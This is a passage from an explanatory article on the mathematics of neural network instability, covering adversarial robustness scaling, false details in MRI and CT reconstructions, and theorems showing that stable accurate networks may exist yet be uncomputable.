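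With one hidden layer of 100 units, there are at most 101 pieces, so 303 examples with alternating labels are enough for this argument. Changing the weights or the loss, or using adversarial training, can't help because this limit holds for every network of that size. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the size of a stable network must depend on the data, and that more data can make the problem worse if the architecture stays the same.

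The full theorem concerns examples drawn at random, and its conditions are much harder to meet. It requires the number of training and test examples together to be at least

C · (q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯)^(3/2),

where q is the number of examples that one perturbation is guaranteed to fool, and the product runs over the hidden layers. There is also a minimum that depends on the permitted probability of failure. The conditions in the proof force C to be about 4 million. For one hidden layer of 100 units and a single fooled example, that makes about 4 billion examples. For 1,000 fooled examples it makes about 130 trillion. A network with 20 hidden layers of 100 units could have up to 10^40 pieces, and no data set will ever be large enough for the theorem to apply to it. Better estimates could reduce C, but even the simple count in the proof requires more examples than there are pieces.

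The stripes are also extremely narrow. The theorem guarantees that the examples are separated, and that the larger network is right around each of them, only up to a distance of (Cn)^(−4), where n is the number of training or test examples, whichever is larger, divided by the permitted probability of failure. For n = 1,000, this distance would be 10^(−12) if C were 1, and it is about 4 × 10^(−39) with the C used in the proof. The comparison between the networks still holds, because the attack changes x₂, which the larger network ignores. But the larger network is only guaranteed to withstand changes to x₁ that are too small for any instrument to measure, which is much weaker stability than an engineer would want.

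The theorem therefore proves that an architecture can be large enough to be accurate but too small to be stable, and that no training method can fix this. It doesn't show that this happens with photographs, whose classes aren't known to alternate in such fine stripes. An engineer with more data can also choose a larger network. Another theorem in the same paper addresses whether any algorithm could find the stable network.

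### Adversarial training and the cost of scale

Adversarial training uses all three resources at once. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖r‖_∞ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + r, y) ],

where the average runs over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. No one can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it with projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. The program starts from a random perturbation and moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then cuts back any value that has moved further than ε, and repeats.

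Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten such steps of size 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. By their estimate, each update of the weights then costs nine times as much as in ordinary training. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million constants on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

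loss ≈ A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of constants in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for fitted values. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In their formula, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

According to the fit, network size and the amount of data should grow at similar rates as computation increases, provided the synthetic images are good. If the images are poor, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network. Earlier record holders had not balanced size and data well. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use, then used more computation to set the record of about 74%.

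The formula also predicts that robust accuracy under this approach will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network took a little over 10^21. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and this one assumes the network designs and training methods of 2024. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that progress depends on finding them.

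They also tested people on the altered photographs, in a small study, and estimate that human accuracy is about 90% too. In roughly one altered photograph in ten, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered photograph of a horse. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, but this is not always true at 8/255 on such small pictures. The best network on RobustBench fails on about 26% of the photographs under attack, and up to 10 of those percentage points could come from pictures that people would also label differently.

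## Why do networks that reconstruct images invent details?

A photograph usually contains enough information for a person to label it, but a shortened scan fits many different images. A network that reconstructs an image from such a scan may therefore fill in some false details. If the network also reconstructs details that barely affect the measurements, a tiny error in the data can make those details appear or vanish.

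### Different images, same measurements

In the inverse problem y = Ax + e, the matrix A turns the list x of pixel values into measurements, and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each measurement is a Fourier coefficient, which gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image. In a typical example from *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020), an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that records a quarter of the coefficients has 16,384 measurements.

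The images z with Az = 0 form the null space of A. Adding one of them to x leaves the measurements unchanged, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az = Ax. For this scan the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

The smallest example has two pixels and a scanner that measures only their sum. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the measurement 1, so a reconstruction method has to return the same answer for both. If it returns (1, 0), it reconstructs the first image correctly, but for the second it erases a bright pixel and invents another. If it returns (0.5, 0.5), its error is 0.71 for both.

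If the second image is (0, 1.01) instead, the sums are 1 and 1.01, so a network can reconstruct both images exactly. But to do so, its output must change by 1.42 when the measurement changes by 0.01, so a measurement error of 0.01 can turn one image into the other.

The general argument takes three steps.

1. Suppose that a network Ψ reconstructs two images x and x′ with errors below η, so that ‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ < η and ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ < η.
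2. By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions are then more than ‖x′ − x‖ − 2η apart.
3. Adding the perturbation A(x′ − x) to the measurements Ax gives exactly Ax′, so it turns the reconstruction of x into the reconstruction of x′.

If the perturbation has norm at most η, the network magnifies it by a factor of at least (‖x′ − x‖ − 2η)/η. The argument applies to reconstruction methods of any architecture, but only if the method recovers both images well.

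Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on an image with and without a small feature that represented a tumour. The feature had a Euclidean length of 0.4 but changed the measurements by only 0.0056. A network that reconstructs both images to within 0.0056 must therefore magnify some perturbation by a factor of about 70. Small perturbations of the measurements made the tumour appear in one reconstruction and disappear from the other. A classical method gave stable results but never showed the tumour.

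Requiring the reconstruction to reproduce the measurements, as some designers do, does not solve the problem, because a network that recovers x and x′ perfectly already meets this requirement. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) fits the measurement exactly even when the true image is (0, 1).

A network can also invent details without being unstable. If the second pixel is zero in every training image, a network may learn to output (y, 0) for a measurement y. Its output never changes by more than the measurement does, but when the true image is (0, 1), it still produces a bright first pixel that isn't there.

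### The 2020 instability tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, whose journal version appeared in 2020, tested six published networks. Four were for MRI and two, Ell 50 and Med 50, were for computed tomography (CT), which measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body. To find a harmful perturbation r of an image x, a program starts from a random r and follows the gradient to increase

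½‖Ψ(A(x + r)) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

The first term grows with the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large perturbations. The researchers also added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to test whether small details survived. They varied the number of measurements as well.

| Network | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | severe false structures | preserved | better images |
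| AUTOMAP | severe distortion | preserved | design does not allow it |
| MRI-VN | severe false structures | moderately degraded | no improvement |
| Med 50 | moderate instability, severe artefacts | not shown | worse images |
| DAGAN | not shown | badly blurred | worse images |
| Ell 50 | not shown | lost completely | much worse images |

The smallest perturbation for Deep MRI was invisible, but it produced structures that a doctor might not recognise as errors. The same network preserved the symbols and letters, although it was trained on heart scans that contained none. Antun and colleagues observe that networks that were very stable in one of these two respects tended to be very unstable in the other. Ell 50's failure is less surprising, because the network was trained only on images of ellipses.

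The results with more measurements matter in practice because operators can change the sampling rate between scans. Classical methods generally give better images with more data, but a network trained for one rate may not, so each rate could need its own network.

These tests don't show how often patients' scans would contain such errors. Antun and colleagues say that the errors may be rare and that only large statistical tests could settle the question. Gottschling and colleagues add that each harmful perturbation they find is surrounded by a small ball of others, so random noise has a nonzero chance of producing one. Their theorem doesn't give the size of that chance. In their experiment with Deep MRI, ordinary random noise created a false dark area. They chose the worst of 100 noise samples by eye, then the worst of 20, and finally used a single sample.

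### Invented vessels in the fastMRI challenges

Facebook and New York University ran public contests, called fastMRI, to reconstruct scans from fewer measurements. Nobody altered the data to cause errors, yet in the 2019 contest, networks that scored well on standard measures of image quality still missed small abnormalities (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*).

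The following year's contest focused more on how well the images showed disease. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reprints three examples of false details from the contest's results. One network added a blood vessel to a brain scan, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with fluid, and a third added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a prominent vessel. Some networks also made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which could hide a disease from the doctor.

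The three faulty images scored 0.964, 0.938 and 0.938 for structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical. The score is an average over the whole image, so a false vessel that covers 100 of 100,000 pixels hardly affects it. According to the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), the organisers found hallucinations in many of the best-performing models. The score is still useful for comparing networks, since radiologists generally preferred the network with the highest score. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) lists evaluation measures and hallucinations among the areas that need research.

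### Networks trained with noise

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They trained more than 25 networks on simple signals, handwritten digits, artificial ellipses and knee scans from fastMRI. They compared these with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that fits the measurements and has small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Under suitable assumptions, the method's error is provably at most a constant times the noise.

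In every setting, some of the networks were at least as robust to the worst perturbations as the classical method. They also had smaller errors under medium to high random noise. On the knee scans, total variation blurred fine details, while the networks produced sharp images. Large perturbations made the networks add tiny vessels, mostly in the fat at the edge of the image, but the classical reconstruction was already badly distorted at that perturbation size.

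Several differences in method help explain the disagreement with Antun and colleagues:

- **Noise in training.** Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. When they left it out for one network, its error on a digit rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the length of the measurements.
- **Attacks on the classical method.** Antun and colleagues searched for perturbations that harmed the networks and then applied the same perturbations to a classical method. Genzel and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation of each method separately.
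- **Measured errors.** Genzel and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and plotted the error against it, while Antun and colleagues mainly compared pictures.

Genzel and colleagues also took perturbed measurements that had made a network draw false ellipses and used total variation to reconstruct the image from them. The same ellipses appeared, so the perturbation had put evidence for them into the data. But noise in training can't explain the whole disagreement, because AUTOMAP was still highly unstable even though, according to Antun and colleagues, its training data also contained added noise.

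The null-space argument suggests that training with noise can make a network more stable but less accurate. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the images (1, 0) and (0, 1.01) are equally common and the training noise is typically 0.1. The measurements 1 and 1.01 are then almost impossible to distinguish, and a network that minimises its average squared error returns about (0.5, 0.5) for either. It is stable because it no longer recovers both images. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint by Colbrook and colleagues, reports an experiment with a similar outcome. Training with noise made a network stable against the worst perturbations the researchers found, but the network almost erased a detail unlike anything in its training images. One such result doesn't prove that every network trained with noise has this weakness, but an average error could easily conceal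 the loss of a small detail.

Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean error is insensitive to some visible distortions, and that even the winning fastMRI networks had missed tiny signs of disease. Robustness also depends on which measurements the scanner takes. In their main test on knee scans, they sampled the Fourier coefficients along lines through the centre. When they used the fastMRI contest's pattern of parallel lines, both the network and total variation produced false lines under attack, even though it included more measurements.

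An automatic diagnosis can be unstable even when the reconstruction it relies on is stable. When Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed digits to a separate classifier, small perturbations made the classifier misread a 9 that people could still recognise. This happened with both the classical reconstruction method and the networks.

### Networks built from a solver

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen designed networks called FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks) for sparse images, which have few large coefficients when written as a sum of wavelets. Wavelets are simple patterns of different sizes and positions. Most natural images are nearly sparse. From here on, x is the list of wavelet coefficients, and A turns these coefficients into measurements.

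The design requires A to satisfy a condition called the robust null space property. In its simplest form, for every set Δ of s positions and every x,

‖x_Δ‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)‖x_Δᶜ‖₁ + γ‖Ax‖₂, with 0 < ρ < 1.

Here x_Δ contains the coefficients in the chosen positions, x_Δᶜ the others, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If Ax = 0, the last term is zero, and x can't have most of its weight in only s positions. So if two images each have at most s nonzero coefficients and their measurements are close, the images are close too.

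The two-pixel scanner fails this test with s = 1 because its null space contains (1, −1), so the condition would require 1 ≤ ρ. With three pixels and the two measurements x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃, the null space consists of multiples of (1, 1, 1), so the condition requires only 1 ≤ 2ρ, which holds for ρ = 1/2. Any two different images with a single bright pixel each now give different measurements, even though there are still fewer measurements than pixels.

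Colbrook and colleagues use a version that sets a separate sparsity limit for each wavelet size. They prove that a suitable random choice of Fourier coefficients satisfies it with high probability. Their network then imitates a program that looks for the x with the smallest value of

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂.

The first term favours sparse images and the second favours images that fit the data. The program starts with a guess and improves it in repeated steps, each made up of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations. Writing the steps out one after another gives the layers of a network. Restarting the program at planned points makes the error fall exponentially as the number of layers grows. An algorithm constructs the network from A, the sparsity limits and a few other constants.

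Colbrook gives the guarantee, up to constant factors, as

‖Ψₙ(y) − x‖₂ ≲ δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where the number of layers is proportional to n. The term δ covers the noise in the measurements and the distance from x to the nearest sparse image. With n = 7, the term e⁻ⁿ is already below 0.001, and after that more layers hardly help. Noise of a given size can change the result only by a proportional amount, whoever or whatever caused it.

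Colbrook and colleagues ran the instability test on a FIRENET with perturbations at least as large as those that ruined AUTOMAP's images. The errors in its images were at most about as large as the perturbations. They also gave a FIRENET the measurements and AUTOMAP's distorted output as a starting point, and the FIRENET repaired the image.

This stability limits accuracy. A detail that makes the image less sparse adds to δ, and adding layers can't remove that error. A detail that barely affects the measurements may be lost, as the tumour was in the classical reconstruction by Gottschling and colleagues. A network that learns from scans can sometimes recover more than a method based on sparsity, but Gottschling and colleagues describe cases in which the more the network improves on such a method, the less stable it becomes. Without conditions like the one on A, there are problems for which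 an accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it.

### Detecting false details

Many newer reconstruction programs use diffusion models, networks trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. The program steers these steps towards images that fit the measurements. Because the results look realistic, false details are harder to notice. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts from plausible but false details, which can be detected only by comparison with the true image. According to the paper, scores for realism, image quality or fit to the data do not directly test whether such details are true.

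Older methods tended to fail more visibly. Doctors could often recognise their cartoon-like artefacts as imaging errors, as Kc, Zeng and Soni (2026) point out in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, a study from the US Food and Drug Administration. Most earlier measures of hallucination rated a whole model, whereas *CHEM* (2025) aims to locate the parts of an image most likely to be false. Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, designed an attack that provokes false details in two leading types of MRI network, so that others can study how to detect such details.

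Hospitals have no true image to compare a reconstruction against, so a practical test must use the measurements. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) constructs a set of images that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, under a realistic model of X-ray noise. It then draws several reconstructions from a diffusion model and flags any outside the set as hallucinations. This catches images that look realistic but conflict with the measurements. But the test scores an image by how likely the measurements would be if that image were correct, so it can't flag a false detail in the null space. Detecting such a detail requires more measurements or reliable knowledge of what the image should contain.

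## If a stable and accurate network exists, can an algorithm find it?

An algorithm can't always find a stable and accurate network, even when one exists. Mathematicians have described families of problems in which every problem has such a network, but no algorithm finds the right one for all of them. An algorithm can read only finitely many digits of its data, and two problems whose data agree in all those digits may need very different networks. This limits how accurate the result can be, but many practical problems don't need more accuracy than that.

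### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

The belief that good networks exist rests largely on the universal approximation theorem. If the nonlinear function σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function, bounded region and tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. The theorem excludes polynomials because a network with one hidden layer and a polynomial σ can compute only polynomials of the same degree or lower. A classifier's labels jump from 0 to 1, so they don't form a continuous function. But as Bastounis and colleagues point out, the theorem still covers training and test sets, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of labelled examples.

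The theorem gives no method for finding the weights. For some problems, knowing that a solution exists is enough to find it. If a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers, a program that tries every list of integers in turn will find one. Networks with rational weights can also be listed and tried in turn, but the program may have only approximate data to check them against, whereas it can check integers in the equation exactly.

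Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed that there is none. So for some equations, nobody can prove from the standard axioms of mathematics either that a solution exists or that none does. Otherwise a program could settle every equation by searching through all possible proofs. Bastounis and colleagues note that networks are different, because mathematicians can prove in every case that the desired network exists, yet no algorithm can find it.

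### Data that an algorithm cannot read in full

Many numbers in scientific data have no exact finite form. The matrix A that describes an MRI scan consists of sines and cosines, and even 1/3 has no finite binary expansion. The theorems therefore assume inexact input. The algorithm can obtain every number to within 2⁻ᵏ, for any k it chooses while it runs, and it must succeed for all approximations within that limit.

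Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, give a small example of what can go wrong. The task is to

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

A unit of x₁ contributes 1 to the required total and a unit of x₂ contributes 1 − δ, but both add equally to the quantity being minimized. If δ is positive, x₁ contributes more, so the solution is (1, 0). If δ is negative, x₂ contributes more, so the solution is (0, 1/(1 − δ)), which is close to (0, 1) when δ is close to zero. If δ is zero, every point on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution.

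No algorithm can solve this for every δ with an error below 1/2:

1. Suppose that δ is 0 and that every approximation the algorithm reads is also 0. The algorithm has to halt at some point, having read δ to within 2⁻ᵏ at best, and it outputs some point p.
2. If δ were 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ, the same readings would still be valid. The algorithm would therefore do the same calculation and output the same p.
3. The correct value of x₁ is 1 in one of these cases and 0 in the other. The first entry of p is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 in one of them.

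The minimum of the cost function is easy to compute, since it is almost 1 in both cases, but the algorithm can't reliably find the point where it occurs.

The same example shows how a stable network can exist but be impossible to find. Replace the 1 on the right-hand side by a measurement y that is zero or positive. The solution is (y, 0) for positive δ and (0, y/(1 − δ)) for negative δ. A single layer of ReLU units can compute either solution exactly without magnifying changes in y, so every δ has a stable and accurate network. But an algorithm that reads finitely many digits of δ can't always choose the right network, because the correct one changes abruptly at δ = 0.

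The difficulty of the problem depends on which values δ can take. If δ can be anything except zero, an algorithm can read its binary digits until it has determined the sign. It always halts, but there is no limit on how long it takes, and for δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it needs more than 330 digits. If δ is always at least 0.01 away from zero, seven digits are enough.

Ordinary software can fail on this problem too. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić ran linprog, a MATLAB solver, on smaller and smaller positive values of δ. Two of its three methods gave exact answers down to 2⁻²⁴. From 2⁻²⁶ on, both gave answers with a Euclidean error of 1.4, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and reported success every time. The solver presumably treats such small differences as zero. Non-computability doesn't explain the errors, because MATLAB's number format stores 1 − 2⁻²⁶ exactly. In a related test with MATLAB's lasso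 routine, much stricter settings gave an accurate answer for δ = 2⁻¹⁵ after 23 minutes, but for δ = 2⁻²⁰ they gave none in 12 hours.

### Three levels of accuracy

Colbrook and colleagues proved that the same obstacle can prevent algorithms from finding networks for inverse problems. In one version of their result, the network should take measurements y and output an x that minimises

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂,

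the expression that their FIRENETs minimise approximately. They also cover two closely related expressions. Colbrook explains that they chose these problems because mathematicians understand them well and use them widely. They are also simpler than recovering the true image, so a proof that even they are out of reach is a stronger result.

Each problem consists of a matrix A with fewer rows than columns and a finite list of measurement vectors. For every n, the training data contain approximations to A and the measurements that are accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ, together with solutions. The first theorem is that for every such problem, some network outputs an exact minimiser for each measurement vector in the list. This is expected, since a large enough network can fit any finite set of points exactly.

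The second theorem concerns finding that network. "K correct digits" means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. For every whole number K above 2 and every number L of training data, there is a family of problems for which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm can produce a network with K correct digits for every problem in the family, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm produces networks with K − 1 correct digits, but any algorithm that does this needs arbitrarily many training data.
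- Some algorithm produces networks with K − 2 correct digits from only L training data.

The problems in the family are well-conditioned by standard measures of sensitivity to error. The solutions in the training data don't remove the obstacle, because they solve the approximate problems rather than the true one. In the earlier example, if the approximation to δ is 0, then (1, 0) correctly solves the approximate problem, even if the true δ is slightly negative and the true solution is close to (0, 1).

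Two copies of that example can produce all three levels in one family. The first copy has 0.003 instead of 1 on the right-hand side and allows δ to be zero. The second has 0.03 and a separate number δ′ that is never zero. An answer of all zeros is always within 0.1 of the solution, so an algorithm can get one correct digit without reading any of the input. An error of at most 0.01 requires the sign of δ′, which an algorithm can always find, but there is no limit on how many digits it may need to read. An error of at most 0.001 would also require a correct choice in the first copy, where no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.0015, so K is 3 for this family.

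The list of measurement vectors is finite, so "arbitrarily many training data" here means ever more precise versions of the same matrix and measurements, not data from more and more patients. Suppose that A has m rows and N columns. For any randomised algorithm, any limit on the amount of data and any probability p below (N − m)/(N − m + 1), some training set makes the algorithm fail to reach K − 1 correct digits or exceed the limit with probability at least p. The fraction is 1/2 if there is one measurement fewer than there are unknowns, and 49,152/49,153 for an image with 65,536 pixels and 16,384 measurements.

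Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 19 measurements of 20 unknowns, using a matrix based on the cosine transform. They tested FIRENETs alongside LISTA networks, which imitate the steps of another classical solver but have trained weights. Each training set had 8,000 samples. The table gives the distance from each network's output to the nearest true minimiser.

| Error ruled out by the theorem | Precision of the data | LISTA error | FIRENET error |
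|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (K = 1) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.2999690 | 0.2597827 |
| 0.1 (K = 1) | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.3000000 | 0.2598050 |
| 0.1 (K = 1) | 2⁻³⁰ | 0.3000000 | 0.2598052 |
| 0.001 (K = 3) | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰ | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 |
| 0.000001 (K = 6) | 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰ | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Every error is larger than 10⁻ᴷ but smaller than ten times that amount, as the theorem predicts. Making the data about a million times as precise made no real difference. The researchers built these inputs to match the theorem, so the test illustrates the obstacle but doesn't show how often it occurs in real scans.

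### Training a classifier

Bastounis and colleagues proved a similar theorem about classifiers of fixed architecture. Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so they consider approximate minimisers, which are networks whose loss is within ε of the lowest that their architecture allows. For each training example, the algorithm only has to output a number close to the output of some approximate minimiser, and it doesn't have to find the weights.

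The training sets have the same striped design as in their theorem about network size, with a faint clue of size δ in x₂. If δ is positive, a network of any given architecture can use the clue to fit the labels perfectly, so every approximate minimiser reproduces them closely. If δ is zero, every network of that architecture misses at least one label by 1/2 or more. The correct output therefore changes abruptly at δ = 0, but an algorithm that has read finitely many digits can't distinguish zero from a small enough positive δ.

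The theorem shows that for every fixed architecture, every randomised algorithm and every probability p below 1/2, there are training sets for which the algorithm's output is wrong by at least 1/4 − 3ε̂/4 with a probability greater than p. The term ε̂ is a limit on how far any single output can be from its label when the loss is at most ε. If ε̂ is 0.1, the error is at least 0.175. Bastounis and colleagues stress that the error is not caused by training that gets stuck at a poor solution, because the theorem also covers algorithms that could search through all possible weights.

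The number of training examples must be at least

3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯,

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For one hidden layer of 100 units, that is 303. This is far fewer than their theorem about network size needs, because here the proof can choose the worst training set instead of relying on random examples. For deep networks, the condition is still out of reach.

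The examples are also much further apart than in the theorem about network size. A formula in Bastounis and colleagues' proof implies that each of the 303 examples keeps its label within a distance of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is tiny but not absurd. However, the examples all have different values of x₁, and a single pixel in an ordinary image file could not represent all those values because it has only 256 possible values.

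### Why more powerful machines do not help

Step 2 of the small example assumes only that the algorithm produces the same output after the same readings. A machine that could solve the halting problem would also have to stop after finitely many readings, so it would make the same mistake. Colbrook and colleagues prove their theorem for such machines too, including those that calculate exactly with real numbers, as long as they receive the data as approximations. A machine that could solve the halting problem could solve the example if it received a program that prints the digits of δ, rather than the digits alone, because it could then work out whether the program ever prints a nonzero digit.

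Randomness helps only a little. When δ is very close to zero, a program that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by tossing a coin is right, or almost right, half the time. No randomised algorithm that always halts can do better for every δ, because close to zero such an algorithm's chance of giving each answer must be almost the same whether δ is positive or negative, and the two chances add up to at most 1.

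A program that is allowed to run forever can do slightly better. It can output (1, 0) a third of the time, output (0, 1) a third of the time, and otherwise read δ until the sign is clear. If δ is very small but not zero, the program succeeds with probability 2/3. If δ is zero, both outputs are correct, and the program fails only in the third of cases where it keeps reading forever. In their work on Smale's ninth problem, which concerns linear programs, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program of this kind can succeed with probability above 2/3 on the hard families they construct.

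Colbrook and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always check whether another algorithm's answer is correct, even when given an approximation of a true solution. Suppose that a solver outputs (1, 0), the known solution is (0, 1), and every reading of δ so far is zero. The checker can't yet tell whether δ is exactly zero, which would make both answers right, or slightly negative, which would make the solver wrong. They conclude that even an algorithm that succeeds half the time would give answers that nobody could trust. This problem arises only close to the jump, because once a program can tell from the readings that δ is positive, it can confirm that (1, 0) is correct.

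### Approximation thresholds and the number of limits

In the example, (1/2, 1/2) is within 1/2 of a solution whenever δ is close enough to zero, but no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. The value 1/2 is an approximation threshold, where the problem changes abruptly from easy to impossible as the allowed error shrinks. Bastounis and colleagues call this phenomenon generalised hardness of approximation. Computer scientists already knew of similar thresholds in discrete problems, such as finding the best route or schedule, where it can be easy to find a solution close to the best one but infeasible to find a slightly better one. Those results usually assume that P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly, but the thresholds for inexact input don't depend on this assumption.

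A problem can have two error thresholds. Below the lower one, no algorithm succeeds. Between the two, an algorithm succeeds, but no one can bound its running time in advance. In Colbrook and colleagues' theorem, accuracies of K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits fall below, between and above the thresholds, respectively.

Both theorems use tools from the Solvability Complexity Index, which classifies problems by the number of limits needed to solve them, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) explains in an informal introduction. A problem has index 0 if an algorithm can compute the answer in finite time. The small example needs one limit. A program can read δ to within 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, … and output (1, 0) each time, unless the reading proves that δ is negative, in which case it outputs an approximation to (0, 1/(1 − δ)) computed from the reading. The outputs converge to a correct solution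 for every δ, but the program can't always identify a step after which they will no longer jump.

Harder problems need two or more nested limits. Finer classes in the hierarchy identify problems where an algorithm can at least confirm one kind of answer, such as every "yes". *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) applies the same tools to diagonal linear networks, an especially simple type. It gives an error bound with a constant that can be arbitrarily large for some matrices A, and proves that no better argument could avoid this growth.

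### How far the theorems apply to real training

Each theorem concerns the worst problem in a family, and an algorithm can fail on that problem but succeed on nearly all the others. Suppose δ in the small example is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An algorithm that reads δ to within 2⁻²⁰ and relies on the sign of the reading can choose wrongly only if δ is within 2⁻²⁰ of zero. The probability of that is about one in a million.

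Colbrook and colleagues reply that their theorem holds for any computable probability distribution on the training data, because drawing a problem's data at random from such a distribution is itself a randomised algorithm, which the theorem already covers. Their reply leaves open how often an algorithm fails when the problems themselves come from a natural distribution.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić address that question with random matrices and say that non-computability "is not rare". They ran standard solvers 1,200 times for each setting on problems with a single measurement and counted how often the answer had at least two correct digits. They state that one solver's success rate falls to zero as the number of unknowns grows when the matrix entries come from a uniform distribution, but they leave the proof to later work. With one measurement, the solution puts all its weight on the largest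 entry of the matrix. The largest two entries tend to be closer together when there are more entries, so the solver has to choose between near ties, as in the small example. But a program that looked for the largest entry would solve most of these problems, so the experiment is better evidence about general-purpose solvers than about the limits of all algorithms.

A problem can also be easy even if no algorithm can solve every problem in its family. Thomas Hales and his colleagues used a computer to prove Kepler's conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Their proof required answers to more than 50,000 questions about linear programs with inexact data. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić show that no algorithm can answer all questions of this type. However, every linear program in the proof had a solution whose objective value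 was strictly below the required limit. Because of this margin, a moderate number of digits was enough to answer each question.

Another objection is that nobody needs the accuracy that the theorems rule out. In a medical scan, noise limits how much of the image anyone can recover, so computing a minimiser to six digits would be pointless. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić largely agree, and offer a theorem to explain why computing minimisers often works in practice. It concerns finding the x with the smallest ‖x‖₁ for which ‖Ax − y‖₂ is at most a noise limit η, when A has the robust null space property and the true signal is nearly sparse. The approximation threshold then lies between η/2 and 16γη/(1 − ρ), where ρ and γ are the constants in that property. An algorithm can find a solution in polynomial time if the permitted error is above the threshold, but no algorithm can do so for every such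 problem if the permitted error is below it. They consider this limit acceptable because the error in recovering the signal is usually proportional to the noise.

The same condition on A makes FIRENETs possible. In general, an x whose cost is close to the lowest can be far from every minimiser, as in the small example. Under the condition, an x with nearly the lowest cost must be close to the true signal, apart from an error of about the size of the noise, so large jumps cannot occur. The guarantee is loose, though, because the theorem on thresholds assumes that γ is above 10 and ρ is above 1/3, which makes the upper limit at least 240 times η.

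Without such a condition, asking for only low accuracy may not be enough to avoid the obstacle. Colbrook and colleagues emphasise that one fixes K first and then constructs the family, so the impossible digit can be the third or the hundredth, depending on the family. K can even be 1 if one wants only the impossibility result, without the two easier levels. The small example is even worse, since no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 there.

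The assumption of inexact input is also open to dispute. A computer file contains exact rational numbers, and known algorithms can find a minimiser of a linear program with exact rational data in polynomial time. With such data, a program can check whether δ is zero. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić respond that the stored numbers often only approximate the true values. An exact solution to the stored problem may then be far from any solution to the true problem, for example when a file contains 0 for a slightly negative δ.

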